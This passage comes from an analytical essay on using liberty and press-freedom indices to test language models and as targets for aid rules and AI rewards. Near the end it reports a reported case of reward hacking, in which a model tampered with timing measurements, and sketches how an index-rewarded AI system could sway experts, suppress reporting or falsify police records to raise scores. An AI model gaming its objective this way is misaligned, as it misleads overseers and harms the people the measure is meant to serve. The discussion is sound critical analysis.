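| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

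Every model preferred democratic leaders in both languages. The average gap was 0.17 in English, about what a model would get by answering 10 of the 39 questions one step more favourably. The average gap in Mandarin was 0.11, with smaller gaps than in English for six models and slightly larger ones for Gemini and Grok. The figures for Claude and Grok are less reliable because both often refused to answer.

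Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that language models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. On average, the models also rated democratic leaders more favourably in Mandarin. They rated authoritarian leaders in Mandarin about as highly as democratic leaders in English. Much of the shift may therefore come from a general tendency to give more favourable answers in Mandarin, with a smaller change in how the models compare the two groups.

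Reducing four regime types to two puts India's prime minister in the same group as China's president. V-Dem's steering committee doesn't officially endorse even the four-way classification. Nord and colleagues count 21 of 179 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence. Moving some of these countries to the other group would probably change the averages only a little, because each group contains dozens of leaders. The classification would be much less suitable for judging how a model treats any particular leader.

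Another part of the study relies more heavily on V-Dem's categories. The researchers asked the models to name role models for 222 nationalities and had another language model classify the politicians among them. On average, it classified 36 per cent of these politicians as authoritarian in English and 42 per cent in Mandarin. They included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad, whom few people would consider neutral choices.

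But the instructions told the classifying model to count members of a government as authoritarian if that government severely violated any of several conditions, including that most adults could vote. Taken literally, this rule would make Abraham Lincoln authoritarian, since women and most black Americans couldn't vote when he was elected. The percentages therefore depend partly on applying a modern definition of democracy to historical figures.

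### Bias, virtue or neither?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues present the preference for democratic leaders as a political bias, which implies that an unbiased model would give democratic and other leaders the same average score. Equal scores would be right only if the two groups governed equally well. If democratic leaders are on average more honest, or run better health services, a fair judge would rate them higher. Democracies also tend to be richer, so a model may rate their leaders higher for prosperity they inherited.

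Someone who values elections for their own sake might call the preference a virtue. An admirer of the mild unelected ruler would reply that how leaders came to power is no evidence of how they handle healthcare. The study has no independent measure of each leader's performance, so it can't show whether a gap of 0.17 is too large or too small, or whether the preference is a bias or a virtue.

A more direct test would describe two invented leaders with the same record on health, growth and corruption, and say that only one of them won a free election. If a model rated the elected leader as better at running hospitals, the election would have affected its judgement about something else. If it only picked the elected leader as the one it would rather live under, that choice would reflect a value that many people share and some reject.

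The change between languages is easier to criticise, because a leader's honesty doesn't depend on the language of the question. Native speakers checked the translations, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain everything. Someone who reads both languages could find the inconsistency by comparing the two answers about each leader, without sorting the leaders.

### When a label decides a sale

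Companies can also use a country's label to decide where to sell their technology. In 2019 Microsoft reportedly refused to supply facial recognition in a country that Freedom House rated Not Free. A company could easily write a fixed rule based on the label, but a single refusal doesn't show that Microsoft had one or that the label was decisive.

Using the index to decide who can buy a system would also depend on exact cut-offs. A well-designed test can avoid this by leaving out borderline countries, but a company has to give every customer an answer. Under a ban on sales to Not Free countries, Thailand's police could have bought the system one year and not the next, after the country's score fell by two points out of 100. Pakistan's police could buy it today and Turkey's could not, even though the two countries have the same total score.

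The label also covers many things that are irrelevant to the sale. Facial recognition cameras threaten people who attend protests, so the company would learn more from Freedom House's question on freedom of assembly, where Thailand scores 1 out of 4. The company would also have to ask what the buyer plans to use the cameras for, since police in a country rated Free can use them against protesters too.

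## Using an index as the answer key for language models

Marking a model's answers against an index requires accurate scores, whereas the Oversight Board's test needed only the right groups. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) marks six models this way on press freedom in 180 countries and concludes that they underestimate it. That conclusion follows only if the index is right.

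### The World Press Freedom Index

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a nonprofit, scores each country's press freedom from 0 to 100 every year. RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026) defines press freedom as journalists' ability to select, produce and spread news in the public interest, without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their safety.

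Economic interference includes pressure from advertisers and owners. Someone who shares Hayek's view of coercion would say that an advertiser who drops a critical newspaper coerces nobody. One RSF question is whether regulation or self-regulation gives journalism priority on digital platforms, and a yes presumably raises the score. A free-market reader might count such regulation as interference with the platforms. The French magazine Conflits argues more broadly in *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026) that the ranking can reflect a Western view and needs more local indicators.

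RSF sends a multiple-choice questionnaire to journalists, researchers, human rights activists and others who know a country's media. The 124 questions fall into five parts, and each part makes up a fifth of the score.

| Part | Questions in 2026 | Share of the index per question |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 35 | 0.57% |
| Legal | 26 | 0.77% |
| Economic | 26 | 0.77% |
| Sociocultural | 22 | 0.91% |
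| Safety | 15, plus a count of abuses | 0.89% |

A question about cultural pressure counts 1.6 times as much as one about political pressure, only because the cultural part has fewer questions. The count of abuses makes up a third of the safety part, or about 7 per cent of the index. RSF gives a murder 100 points, a prison term 25 to 50 depending on its length, and an arrest or physical attack 1 point, then adjusts for population. A country with no recorded abuses gets full marks for this item.

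In its invitation to take part in the 2024 edition, RSF called the index "a vital advocacy tool for putting pressure on governments". Advocates can measure accurately, but RSF promises respondents that it will never publish their names or answers, so outsiders can't check individual answers as they can with V-Dem. RSF's account of its method also doesn't mention a margin of error or a correction for strict and lenient raters, both of which V-Dem's measurement model provides.

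### Six models, 117 questions

Loaiza and colleagues took the 117 questions of the 2024 edition and put a country's name in front of each. The models chose from the listed answers. The best answer earned 100 points and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced between them, and the averages gave each country a score on RSF's scale. The study then defines

misalignment = model's score − index score.

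If a model scores a country 60 and RSF scores it 75, the model's misalignment is −15. The table shows the main results for the six models, all of which are now old.

| Model | Developer's home country | Countries rated below the index | Estimated gap in points | Extra points for home country, main text | Extra points for home country, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | 97% | −16.8 | +8.1 | +5.5 |
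| Gemini 1.5 | United States | 96% | −16.8 | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 93% | −16.0 | +9.2 | not listed |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 89% | −16.6 | +1.9 | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large | France | 87% | −11.9 | +2.3 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | 71% | −5.6 | +11.5 | +26.5 |

In the abstract, the models rate between 71 and 93 per cent of countries as less free than RSF does, but the upper figure in the results section is 97 per cent. The figures for the home countries conflict more seriously. Loaiza and colleagues report that five of the six models favoured their developer's country, with Mistral as the exception, yet the main text reports a small positive effect for Mistral. Falcon's effect is about ten times as large in the appendix as in the main text.

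The models were also harshest on the freest countries. Loaiza and colleagues fitted the equation

misalignment = a + b × (index score) + error

and found that b was about −0.25 for the six models together. If one country scores 10 points higher than another on the index, the models' scores for it are on average only about 7.5 points higher.

### When a model and the index disagree

Suppose a model scored every country exactly 17 points below the index. It would rank all 180 countries in the same order as RSF, yet the study would record it as underestimating press freedom in every one. Its scores would suggest strict standards more than ignorance. The answer options leave plenty of room for strictness, since "Yes, somewhat" and "Not very" don't specify how transparent a broadcasting licence procedure has to be. RSF's respondents may be lenient about their own countries, or the models may be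 too severe, and the difference between the scores can't show which.

The dates differ too. RSF's 2024 edition mainly describes 2023, while the models answered in early 2025, and the study's sample questions give no year. A model that knew of a recent crackdown could score worse because its information was more current than the index. This may matter for particular countries, but it can hardly explain a worldwide gap of 17 points.

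The scoring alone could produce some of the harshness towards free countries. In the study's sample question, the middle answer is "No opinion", which earns 50 points under the published rule. A model that gave RSF's answer to 80 per cent of the questions and "No opinion" to the rest would give about 82 points to a country with 90 on the index, and about 26 to a country with 20. It would seem too hard on the free country and too soft on the repressive one, with a b of −0.2, although its only departure from RSF was to answer "No opinion". How much this contributed depends on how often the models chose that answer.

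Random error in the index pushes b in the same direction. If RSF's score for a country is too high by chance, the country looks freer than it is and the model's score looks too low, so even a flawless model would appear to underrate the freest countries the most. For random error alone to produce a b of −0.25, it would have to make up a quarter of the variation in the index scores. The index probably contains less error than that, so random error can explain only part of the pattern.

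Loaiza and colleagues left RSF's count of abuses out of the models' scores and expected that including it would have lowered the scores further. In safe countries, including it would probably have raised them, because a country with no recorded abuses gets 100 for that item. The effect is small, and they say their results held when they dropped the whole safety part.

To support their choice of the index as the answer key, they compared it with surveys of how many people trust the news. For 2024, after they removed Finland, Hong Kong, Kenya and Nigeria as outliers, the index explained about 9 per cent of the variation in trust among 41 countries. Even a strong link would be weak evidence that the index is accurate, because people can trust a press that isn't free. In Hong Kong, for example, 55 per cent of people trusted the news, while RSF gave the territory 43 points.

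None of this shows that the models are right. Their gaps range from −5.6 to −16.8, so they can't all be right about the level of press freedom, and they disagree most about the freest countries. The study shows that the models and RSF's respondents answer the same questionnaire differently. Calling the difference an underestimate assumes that the respondents are right, and Loaiza and colleagues list their reliance on a single benchmark as a limitation.

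The finding that models favour their home countries is the one that depends least on the index. Subtracting RSF's score from two models' ratings of China doesn't change the difference between those ratings. The Chinese models rated China more favourably than the Western models did, and DeepSeek rated it nearly 20 points above the index. The difference between the Chinese and Western models is suspicious even if one rejects RSF's method. But the developer's nationality isn't the only influence, because Qwen also rated the United States and the United Arab Emirates favourably.

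### Do free countries look worse because they criticise themselves?

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the models' low scores come from free-press coverage in their training data. Journalists in free countries report on threats to their own freedom, and negative news spreads further than positive news, so the training text contains a lot of criticism of those countries. Censors elsewhere suppress similar criticism. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and it explains only why the models scored free countries further below the index than other countries. GPT-4 scored all but about five of the 180 countries below the index, so it must have scored most repressive countries below it too.

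There is better evidence that censorship affects training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments influence models by controlling the media that models learn from. They found that models lean more towards the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. But the sample questions in the press freedom study are in English, and a country's censors have much less control over what foreigners write about it in English.

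If self-criticism made models too hard on free countries in general, they should also be too hard on them when answering questions about democracy. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) provides a partial check. In the study, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B answered V-Dem's questions on 53 indicators in 171 countries for 2023, at a total cost of less than €150.

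The models came closest to V-Dem's experts in countries where the experts agreed with one another, which are mostly rich democracies. In the preprint, Weidmann and colleagues report that different experts' ratings typically varied by about 0.25 points for Denmark and Switzerland and by about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Models rating press freedom showed nearly the opposite pattern. Because the topics and models differ, the V-Dem result doesn't refute the self-criticism explanation, but it is evidence against a general bias towards seeing free countries as worse than they are. V-Dem's answer options are also more detailed than RSF's "Yes, somewhat", so they leave less room for strictness. The format of RSF's questionnaire may therefore explain part of the harshness that Loaiza and colleagues attribute to training data.

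### A difference or an error?

On scales that typically run from 0 to 4, GPT-4o scored countries an average of 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's experts did, and its scores were lower in about 80 per cent of countries. Llama scored countries an average of 0.50 points higher than the experts, and its scores were higher in 97 per cent of countries. The gaps were widest where the experts disagreed most with each other.

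For each country, Weidmann and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each model's answers and the experts' across the 53 indicators. It averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Both models could thus distinguish a country's stronger institutions from its weaker ones fairly well, even where their overall ratings differed from the experts'.

They call the gap a "difference" instead of an error because nobody knows the true value. Elsewhere they inconsistently describe one model as "too pessimistic", but the principle is sound, and Loaiza and colleagues should have adopted it. If V-Dem's experts have become too gloomy, as Little and Meng suspect, Llama's optimistic scores could be closer to the truth than the experts' scores.

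The answer key is least reliable where experts disagree, which is also where the models depart from it most. But random uncertainty would produce gaps in both directions, and each model's gaps nearly always went the same way. Each model therefore differs systematically from the experts, and since the models lean in opposite directions, at least one of them must be wrong.

Averaging the two models' answers reduced the gap to about 0.1 points because one model's answers happened to be low and the other's high. Weidmann and colleagues warn that users have to measure such biases before combining models, which requires human ratings.

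### Newer models and remembered scores

In *JEV versus LLMs* (October 2026), Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the V-Dem test with three current models. JEV is a commercial model that gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. GPT-6 Luna is a cheaper OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is a model that anyone can download. The table includes their recalculated figures for the two older models.

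| Model | Average correlation with experts | Average difference in points | Same answer as V-Dem | Same answer, where V-Dem's had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |

The newer models are closer to the experts in overall level, but they still give a different answer almost half the time, though about nine in ten of their answers are within one step of V-Dem's. All three newer models tend to give more pessimistic answers than the experts, so averaging them wouldn't cancel out the bias as it did for GPT-4o and Llama.

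The last column covers 877 of the 9,041 answers. The newer models do no better on these than GPT-4o, within a point or two. Their answers may reflect what a country is usually like and miss what happened recently. But answers that change from one year to the next often concern borderline cases, which any rater would find hard, so the weaker results alone don't show that the models rely on old information.

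The newer models may also have been trained on the answer key. Weidmann and colleagues used V-Dem's 2024 release because it came out after GPT-4o and Llama were trained. But it was public before the three newer models were trained, and Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that this may favour them in the comparison. The older models may have been trained on many of the answers too, because earlier releases were already public and about 90 per cent of V-Dem's answers for 2023 were the same as for 2022.

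Copying V-Dem's answers for 2022 would match about 90 per cent of those for 2023, while the best model matched 54 per cent, so the models clearly aren't reproducing the whole table from memory. They may still have memorised parts of it, or articles that quote it, in which case their agreement with V-Dem isn't independent evidence that either is right.

Denney and DiGiuseppe looked for signs of memorization in another test, in which JEV judged which of two European parties was further to the right. Its judgments correlated more strongly with manifesto-based scores for parties that a well-known expert survey also covered (0.62) than for other parties (0.47). Memorization of the survey would produce this gap, but so would having less information about small countries, because most of the parties missing from the survey came from countries it hadn't covered that year.

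In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade. Because V-Dem is almost certainly in the training data, Songhori calls the models' agreement with it "concurrent consistency" rather than accuracy. For civil society, the correlation with V-Dem was 0.89 in China and 0.87 in France for levels, but only 0.66 and 0.40 for changes from one decade to the next, which are harder to get right from the general trend alone.

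Testing models on events after their training would prevent them from reciting scores from their training data, but they would need news reports or a web search for information about those events. The tester would then have to block the index's pages and articles that quote them, or the models could look up the answer.

Even a tester who has ruled out that a model memorized V-Dem's ratings usually can't find out why the experts chose a 2 instead of a 3. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann point out that the experts don't record the facts behind their ratings. They propose that models gather background information with references, which the experts can then verify. Critics could check this information when a model and an expert disagree.

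### When an index can be the answer key

An index is a safe answer key when the question names the index. If a tester asks what rank RSF gave the United States in its 2026 edition, the answer is 64th, according to GIJN (2026), a network of investigative journalists. RSF's published ranking settles this however one defines press freedom, and the tester wants to know whether the model has memorised it. The question has to include the edition because the United States fell seven places that year, according to UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index* (2026), so the correct answer for the 2025 edition would be 57th.

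A model that repeats an index's finding without naming the source can turn a correct report into a doubtful claim. RSF (2026) says the average score has never been lower in the index's 25 years. A model should be able to repeat that as RSF's finding, but it is less certain as a statement about the world, partly because RSF introduced a new method in 2022 and the comparison includes scores from before and after the change.

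Narrow factual questions can also have an answer key. RSF asks its respondents whether the authorities interrupted access to the internet or social media in the past 12 months, and well-informed people should nearly always agree on the answer. RSF also asks whether courts convict journalists "unjustly", which depends on the respondent's view of the law. RSF doesn't publish the answers for each country, so its index can't serve as the key even for the narrow questions. A tester would need a record of internet shutdowns, or another source that publishes its details.

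Scoring for broader judgements has to allow for uncertainty. A tester could accept any answer within V-Dem's margin of error, or preferably a wider range, since that margin is narrow. The tester could also use the experts' individual ratings. If three of six experts chose 2, two chose 3 and one chose 1, a model that answered 3 could get partial credit.

Asking models for probabilities is better still, because it reveals overconfidence. In the V-Dem test, GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91 per cent, but only 52 per cent matched the experts' answers. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its success rate. JEV's average answer, weighted by those probabilities, also correlated better with V-Dem (0.75) than its single most likely answer did (0.68), so a test that accepts only one answer discards some useful information.

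Allowing for uncertainty helps with random error but not with disputed definitions. Suppose two models agree on every fact about a country where advertisers punish critical newspapers but the state doesn't interfere with the press. One follows RSF's definition and gives the country a low score, while the other counts only coercion and gives it a high one. A wider margin might accept both scores, but it would hide the disagreement. The tester has to state the definition in the question, or ask about advertisers and the state separately.

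Regulators may soon have to make the same distinction. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy about AI companies training models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". "How free is the press in India?" sounds like a factual question. If a regulator used an index as the answer key, a company could be accused of distortion because its model defined freedom differently from the index's publisher.

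## Using an index as a goal: aid rules, Doing Business and an AI's reward

An AI system rewarded for raising a country's score on a liberty index has a reason to change the country, or at least the score, whereas a model graded against the index only loses marks when it disagrees. Governments have been in a similar position for two decades, because aid, investment and prestige have depended partly on scores that outsiders publish.

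### Aid for countries that pass a scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is a US government agency that gives poorer countries large grants, usually under multi-year agreements called compacts. *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, traces the agency to a 2002 proposal by President George W. Bush, who wanted objective criteria for identifying well-governed countries.

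For years, one of those criteria used Freedom House's scores. A country needed more than 17 of the 40 points for political rights or more than 25 of the 60 for civil liberties, as Devex reported when the agency adopted the rule. MCC chose the 17-point threshold in consultation with Freedom House. Both thresholds fall where a rating of 5 becomes a 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, in Freedom House's conversion table. A country also had to score above its income group's median on control of corruption and pass at least half of the indicators.

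A country could clear this hurdle with either of its Freedom House scores. The country with the mild unelected ruler would have cleared it with its 60 points for civil liberties, without holding an election.

MCC changed the rules in October 2025. Under its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators. It must also score above 25 on the Personal Freedom indicator and pass either Control of Corruption or a new Government Accountability indicator, which has a pass mark of 17.

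The numbers 17 and 25 survive from the old rules, but they now apply to different data. MCC's *Personal Freedom Indicator* gives the new formula, which starts from the World Bank's Voice and Accountability measure, a combination of up to 22 sources on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5:

Personal Freedom = 16.16 × Voice and Accountability + 37.24.

MCC (2025) explains that a regression on past data produced the two constants, so that the agency could keep its old pass mark. A score of 25 now corresponds to −0.76 on the Bank's scale. Freedom House's ratings still count, but only as one of the Bank's sources. V-Dem's liberal component is also among the sources for the scorecard's Rule of Law indicator, and the RSF press freedom index is among those for Freedom of Information.

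The Bank's measure includes whether citizens can take part in choosing their government, so elections now affect an indicator named for personal freedom. Thailand shows how much a change of source can matter. With its latest Freedom House scores, 11 and 22, it would fail both of the old tests. Yet Charles Kenny's *The Millennium Challenge Corporation’s New Country Scorecards Discriminate Against Development Impact*, published by the Center for Global Development, lists Thailand among the countries that pass the whole new scorecard. The Bank's figures describe 2023, so the dates differ, but nobody would attribute the pass to a gain in freedom.

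Kenny's main complaint is that fixed pass marks favour richer countries, because scores for voice and accountability rise with income. By his count, 62 per cent of countries in the agency's highest income group pass the scorecard, compared with 33 per cent in the lowest. An AI system rewarded for working with high-scoring countries would also favour richer ones. Rewarding improvement instead would reduce that bias, but yearly changes in scores are small and contain more error than the scores themselves.

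Passing doesn't guarantee a grant, because the agency's board also weighs other matters, including the "America First priorities" in the 2025 rules. According to MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026*, the board chose Ecuador for a compact in December 2025. Ecuador is on Kenny's list of countries that the old corruption hurdle would have stopped.

### Did governments reform?

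The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) claims that governments carry out reforms in the hope of qualifying for its aid, which it calls the "MCC effect". It cites a survey in which 92 per cent of respondents believed its criteria had affected reform in their country. This is weak evidence, because respondents can easily overestimate how much the criteria contributed to a reform.

Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform* gives a more careful count. Two researchers spent ten years assembling 14,000 observations of how 118 governments responded to the criteria, and found evidence of an effect in 45 countries, or 38 per cent, between 2004 and 2010.

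USAID OIG (2018), from the US aid agency's inspector general, describes a less favourable result. Researchers compared changes over time in countries that had an incentive to reform with changes in countries that didn't, and also compared countries just above a pass mark with those just below it. Hundreds of these comparisons produced about as many significant negative results as positive ones, which is roughly what chance would produce if the scorecard had no effect.

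The two findings can both be right, because the first concerns whether governments responded to the criteria and the second whether countries with more reason to respond ended up with better results. A government may set up a committee and draft a law without changing its score. Timing may also matter. Öhler and co-authors found that control of corruption improved markedly just after the agency's creation was announced, and that the incentive seemed to weaken as governments grew unsure when money would come and how much. The agency has since given them more reason for doubt. Kenny reports that it recently abandoned agreements with ten countries, nine of them in its poorest group.

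These results show that some governments organise themselves around a scorecard. By 2008, according to MCC, governments had set up "indicator monitoring units" and opened talks with the institutions that supply the scores. Such talks can correct real mistakes, but they also let a government lobby its raters. None of the results isolates civil liberties, so they don't show that the old Freedom House thresholds made anyone freer.

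The MCC Eligibility Office in Liberia's finance ministry held a four-day retreat on the scorecard in October 2026. AllAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that one official there warned that eligibility alone should not be the final objective. The next month, allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) announced that the country had passed 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than it needed. It did poorly on girls' schooling, child health and access to credit. When a country has to pass only half the indicators, its government can concentrate on the ones that are easiest to pass.

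MCC prefers indicators that governments can influence, because others give them no incentive to improve. But if a government can easily influence an indicator, it can often do so with superficial changes.

### How Doing Business ended

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking provides clearer evidence of reform on paper. From 2003 the Bank scored countries on how easily a firm could do things such as start up, get permits, pay taxes and trade. Several governments made their rank a goal. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's government to move the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. After Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of the top 50, India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

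*Doing Business* was based mostly on what experts said the law required of a standard firm in a country's largest business city, or its two largest in the most populous countries. Russia could therefore improve its rank by changing the rules only in Moscow and St Petersburg, and India by changing them only in Delhi and Mumbai. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the ranking's figures for legally required delays with what managers of actual firms reported in surveys, and found that the legal figures described the firms' experience very poorly. Under the same law, some firms got a permit in days and others waited months, which suggests that connections mattered more than the published procedure.

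The World Bank suspended the Doing Business ranking in August 2020 and ended it in September 2021, after finding that its own staff had altered data in two editions.

| | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62nd | 63rd |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34th | 28th |

WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed the Chinese figure while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments and after Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank. Staff first tried changing the method, for example by adding Hong Kong's data to China's, then raised individual Chinese scores until the country kept its previous place. In the 2020 edition, they changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it replaced Jordan as the most improved country. The investigators blamed the changes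 to China's data on pressure from senior managers, including Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. She rejected the findings. By 2021 she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed them and kept her in office.

Changing only a few answers moved China seven places in the ranking. The changes to Saudi Arabia's data moved its overall rank by just one place, but they were enough to change which country was reported as the most improved.

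The World Bank replaced *Doing Business* with *Business Ready*, which covered 50 economies in its first edition in 2024. *Business Ready* combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, covers public services as well as rules, and publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recompute the scores. It scores each topic but gives no overall ranking. These changes make cosmetic reforms easier to detect and leave no overall rank for a president to set as a target by decree. But users can still set targets based on the topic scores. The Center for Global Development notes that the MCC scorecard used *Doing Business* until that index ended, and that several of the scorecard's indicators now draw on *Business Ready*.

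### Goodhart's law and what a proxy leaves out

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A short legal procedure for registering a firm may once have been a fair sign that a government treated businesses well, but after short procedures brought governments prestige, they became a sign that a government wanted that prestige.

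Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a related problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values every attribute used to describe the world but gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of them. The model assumes that more of any attribute is better, that the system keeps looking for ways to raise the proxy, and that resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Under these assumptions, the system drives every omitted attribute down to its minimum, because doing so frees resources for the attributes the proxy includes. The paper also gives the conditions under which the person's loss has no limit.

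Suppose a government has 10 units of effort to divide between courts, which the proxy measures, and elections, which it doesn't. The value to citizens is the square root of the effort on courts plus the square root of the effort on elections, so each extra unit on either helps less than the one before.

| Effort on courts | Effort on elections | Proxy | Value to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
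| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first, raising the proxy helps citizens, because the government had neglected the courts. Past the middle row, raising it further hurts them. Someone who watched only the first half would conclude that the proxy worked.

The assumptions limit how far the result applies. A chatbot that gives occasional advice to a ministry doesn't have the power to push anything to its minimum. Some freedoms also support one another. If a government can't run honest courts for long without elections, a system that aims for good courts has a reason to protect elections too. The close correlation between the *Human Freedom Index* and democracy is consistent with this, but the data come from countries that nobody was steering towards a high score.

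The theorem also requires an agreed list of what people value. A democrat would say that an index without elections is missing an attribute, while someone who defines freedom as the absence of coercion would consider elections a different subject. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The objective can refer to the full state of the world, for example by discouraging changes in whatever it doesn't mention, or people can revise it as they see the results. The first remedy still requires somebody to list the attributes, and the second requires that people remain able to object.

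AI systems exploit gaps in their objectives, a behaviour known as reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. For instance, when asked to make a program run faster, it tampered with the timing. On another set of tasks, it cheated in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. METR thought cheating was more common on the first set partly because the model could see exactly how its work would be scored.

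That finding is a problem for liberty indices. Their publishers disclose questions, formulas and weights so that critics can check them, but a system trained to raise the score could read the same documents. Keeping the method secret would be a poor solution, because nobody could then tell which contested assumptions the score contained.

### One bargain and three scores

No AI developer has publicly reported training a system to raise a liberty index. One could have done so without reporting it, since developers publish little about their training rewards, but the known uses of these indices in AI are the tests and comparisons described in earlier sections. This section therefore uses a hypothetical case to show what such a system would have reason to do.

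Country G holds fair elections but has mediocre courts, police and trade policy. Its government accepts an AI adviser's proposal to abolish national elections and the right to vote in them, and to focus instead on achieving excellent courts, safe streets and low tariffs. Opposition parties remain legal, and the press is as free as before. Country H adopts the same proposal, but its elections were already rigged and it was repressive in most other ways.

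| | G before | G after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, total out of 100 | 72 | 60 | 25 | 28 |
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy index (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| *Human Freedom Index* (0 to 10) | 7.33 | 8.00 | 4.33 | 6.00 |

Freedom House adds up points across its questions. Suppose G starts with 3 on every question except those on judges, due process and physical safety, where it has 2. Abolition reduces its score to 0 on six questions: the three on elections and those on the opposition's prospects, domination by unaccountable rulers, and whether elected leaders set policy. G loses 18 points this way and gains only 6 from perfect courts and policing. The trade reform adds no points because no question covers tariffs in general. G falls from Free to Partly Free. H starts with 1 on every question, so it loses 6 points from abolition and gains 9 from better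 courts and policing.

V-Dem's product terms make the bargain much worse for G. Suppose G starts with full marks for elected officials and suffrage and 0.8 for clean elections, association and expression. Its electoral score then falls from 0.68 to 0.20, because the half of the formula that multiplies these scores together becomes zero. The liberal component stays the same, because two of its three parts, on equality before the law and on judges' power over the executive, rise from 0.6 to 0.9, while the part on the legislature falls from 0.6 to 0 once nobody elects it. Even a perfect liberal component would give G an overall score of only 0.31.

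Multiplication protects elections only where they already work. H has 0.1 for clean elections and 0.2 for association and expression, so its product is close to zero before the bargain, and losing its elections would barely lower it. If each part of H's liberal component starts at 0.2 and its courts become as good as G's, its index doubles. Perhaps it should, since H's people gave up a rigged vote and got honest judges. But if courts were easier to fix, a system rewarded for the score would have no reason to try fair elections first.

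The *Human Freedom Index* has no category for elections, so it rises in both countries. In G, the categories for the rule of law, security, the legal system and trade go from 6 to 8 while the other eight stay at 8. If G also banned opposition parties, its score would fall by about 0.2 at most and still be higher than it was originally.

The three publishers could agree on every fact about G's bargain, yet a system that maximised one of their indices would recommend it and a system that maximised either of the others would oppose it. The choice of index would therefore determine whether millions of people kept the vote, without anyone having argued the question in those terms. Choosing V-Dem wouldn't avoid the problem, because its index leaves out taxes and trade, and a system maximising it could just as readily sacrifice those freedoms for small electoral gains.

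### Raising the score without raising freedom

In the example, the courts really improve. A system could also work on the people and records that produce the score.

If many well-written briefings persuaded three of a country's five V-Dem experts that censorship had eased, V-Dem's estimate of the country's freedom from censorship would rise. V-Dem would give less weight to the ratings of the two experts who were right, because they would now disagree with the others. The experts' anonymity makes it harder to bribe or threaten them, but an AI system that shaped what everyone in the field read could influence them without knowing their names. The danger would grow if index publishers used language models to gather background for the experts, because one AI system could then write material for another to pass on to them.

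If no journalist reports an abuse, Freedom House's analysts may never learn of it and would leave last year's score unchanged. Their checklist includes questions about censorship and self-censorship, so they would eventually detect crude suppression. They would take longer to notice a government that buried bad news under harmless stories.

The most direct way to raise an index score without increasing freedom is through the statistics it uses. Homicide counts for far more than torture in the *Human Freedom Index*, so police could raise a country's score more by recording killings as accidents than by ending torture. The index also counts attacks on journalists. That count would improve if fear stopped all critical reporting, because police would have no critical journalists to arrest, though ratings of self-censorship might not improve.

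Because V-Dem rates election fraud only in election years, a system rewarded each year could also neglect the electoral rolls for three years and lose no reward until the fourth.

World Bank staff altered Doing Business scores under pressure from people they could name. If an AI system influenced experts, newspapers and police records a little at a time, its interference might be harder to investigate.

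### Countries or people

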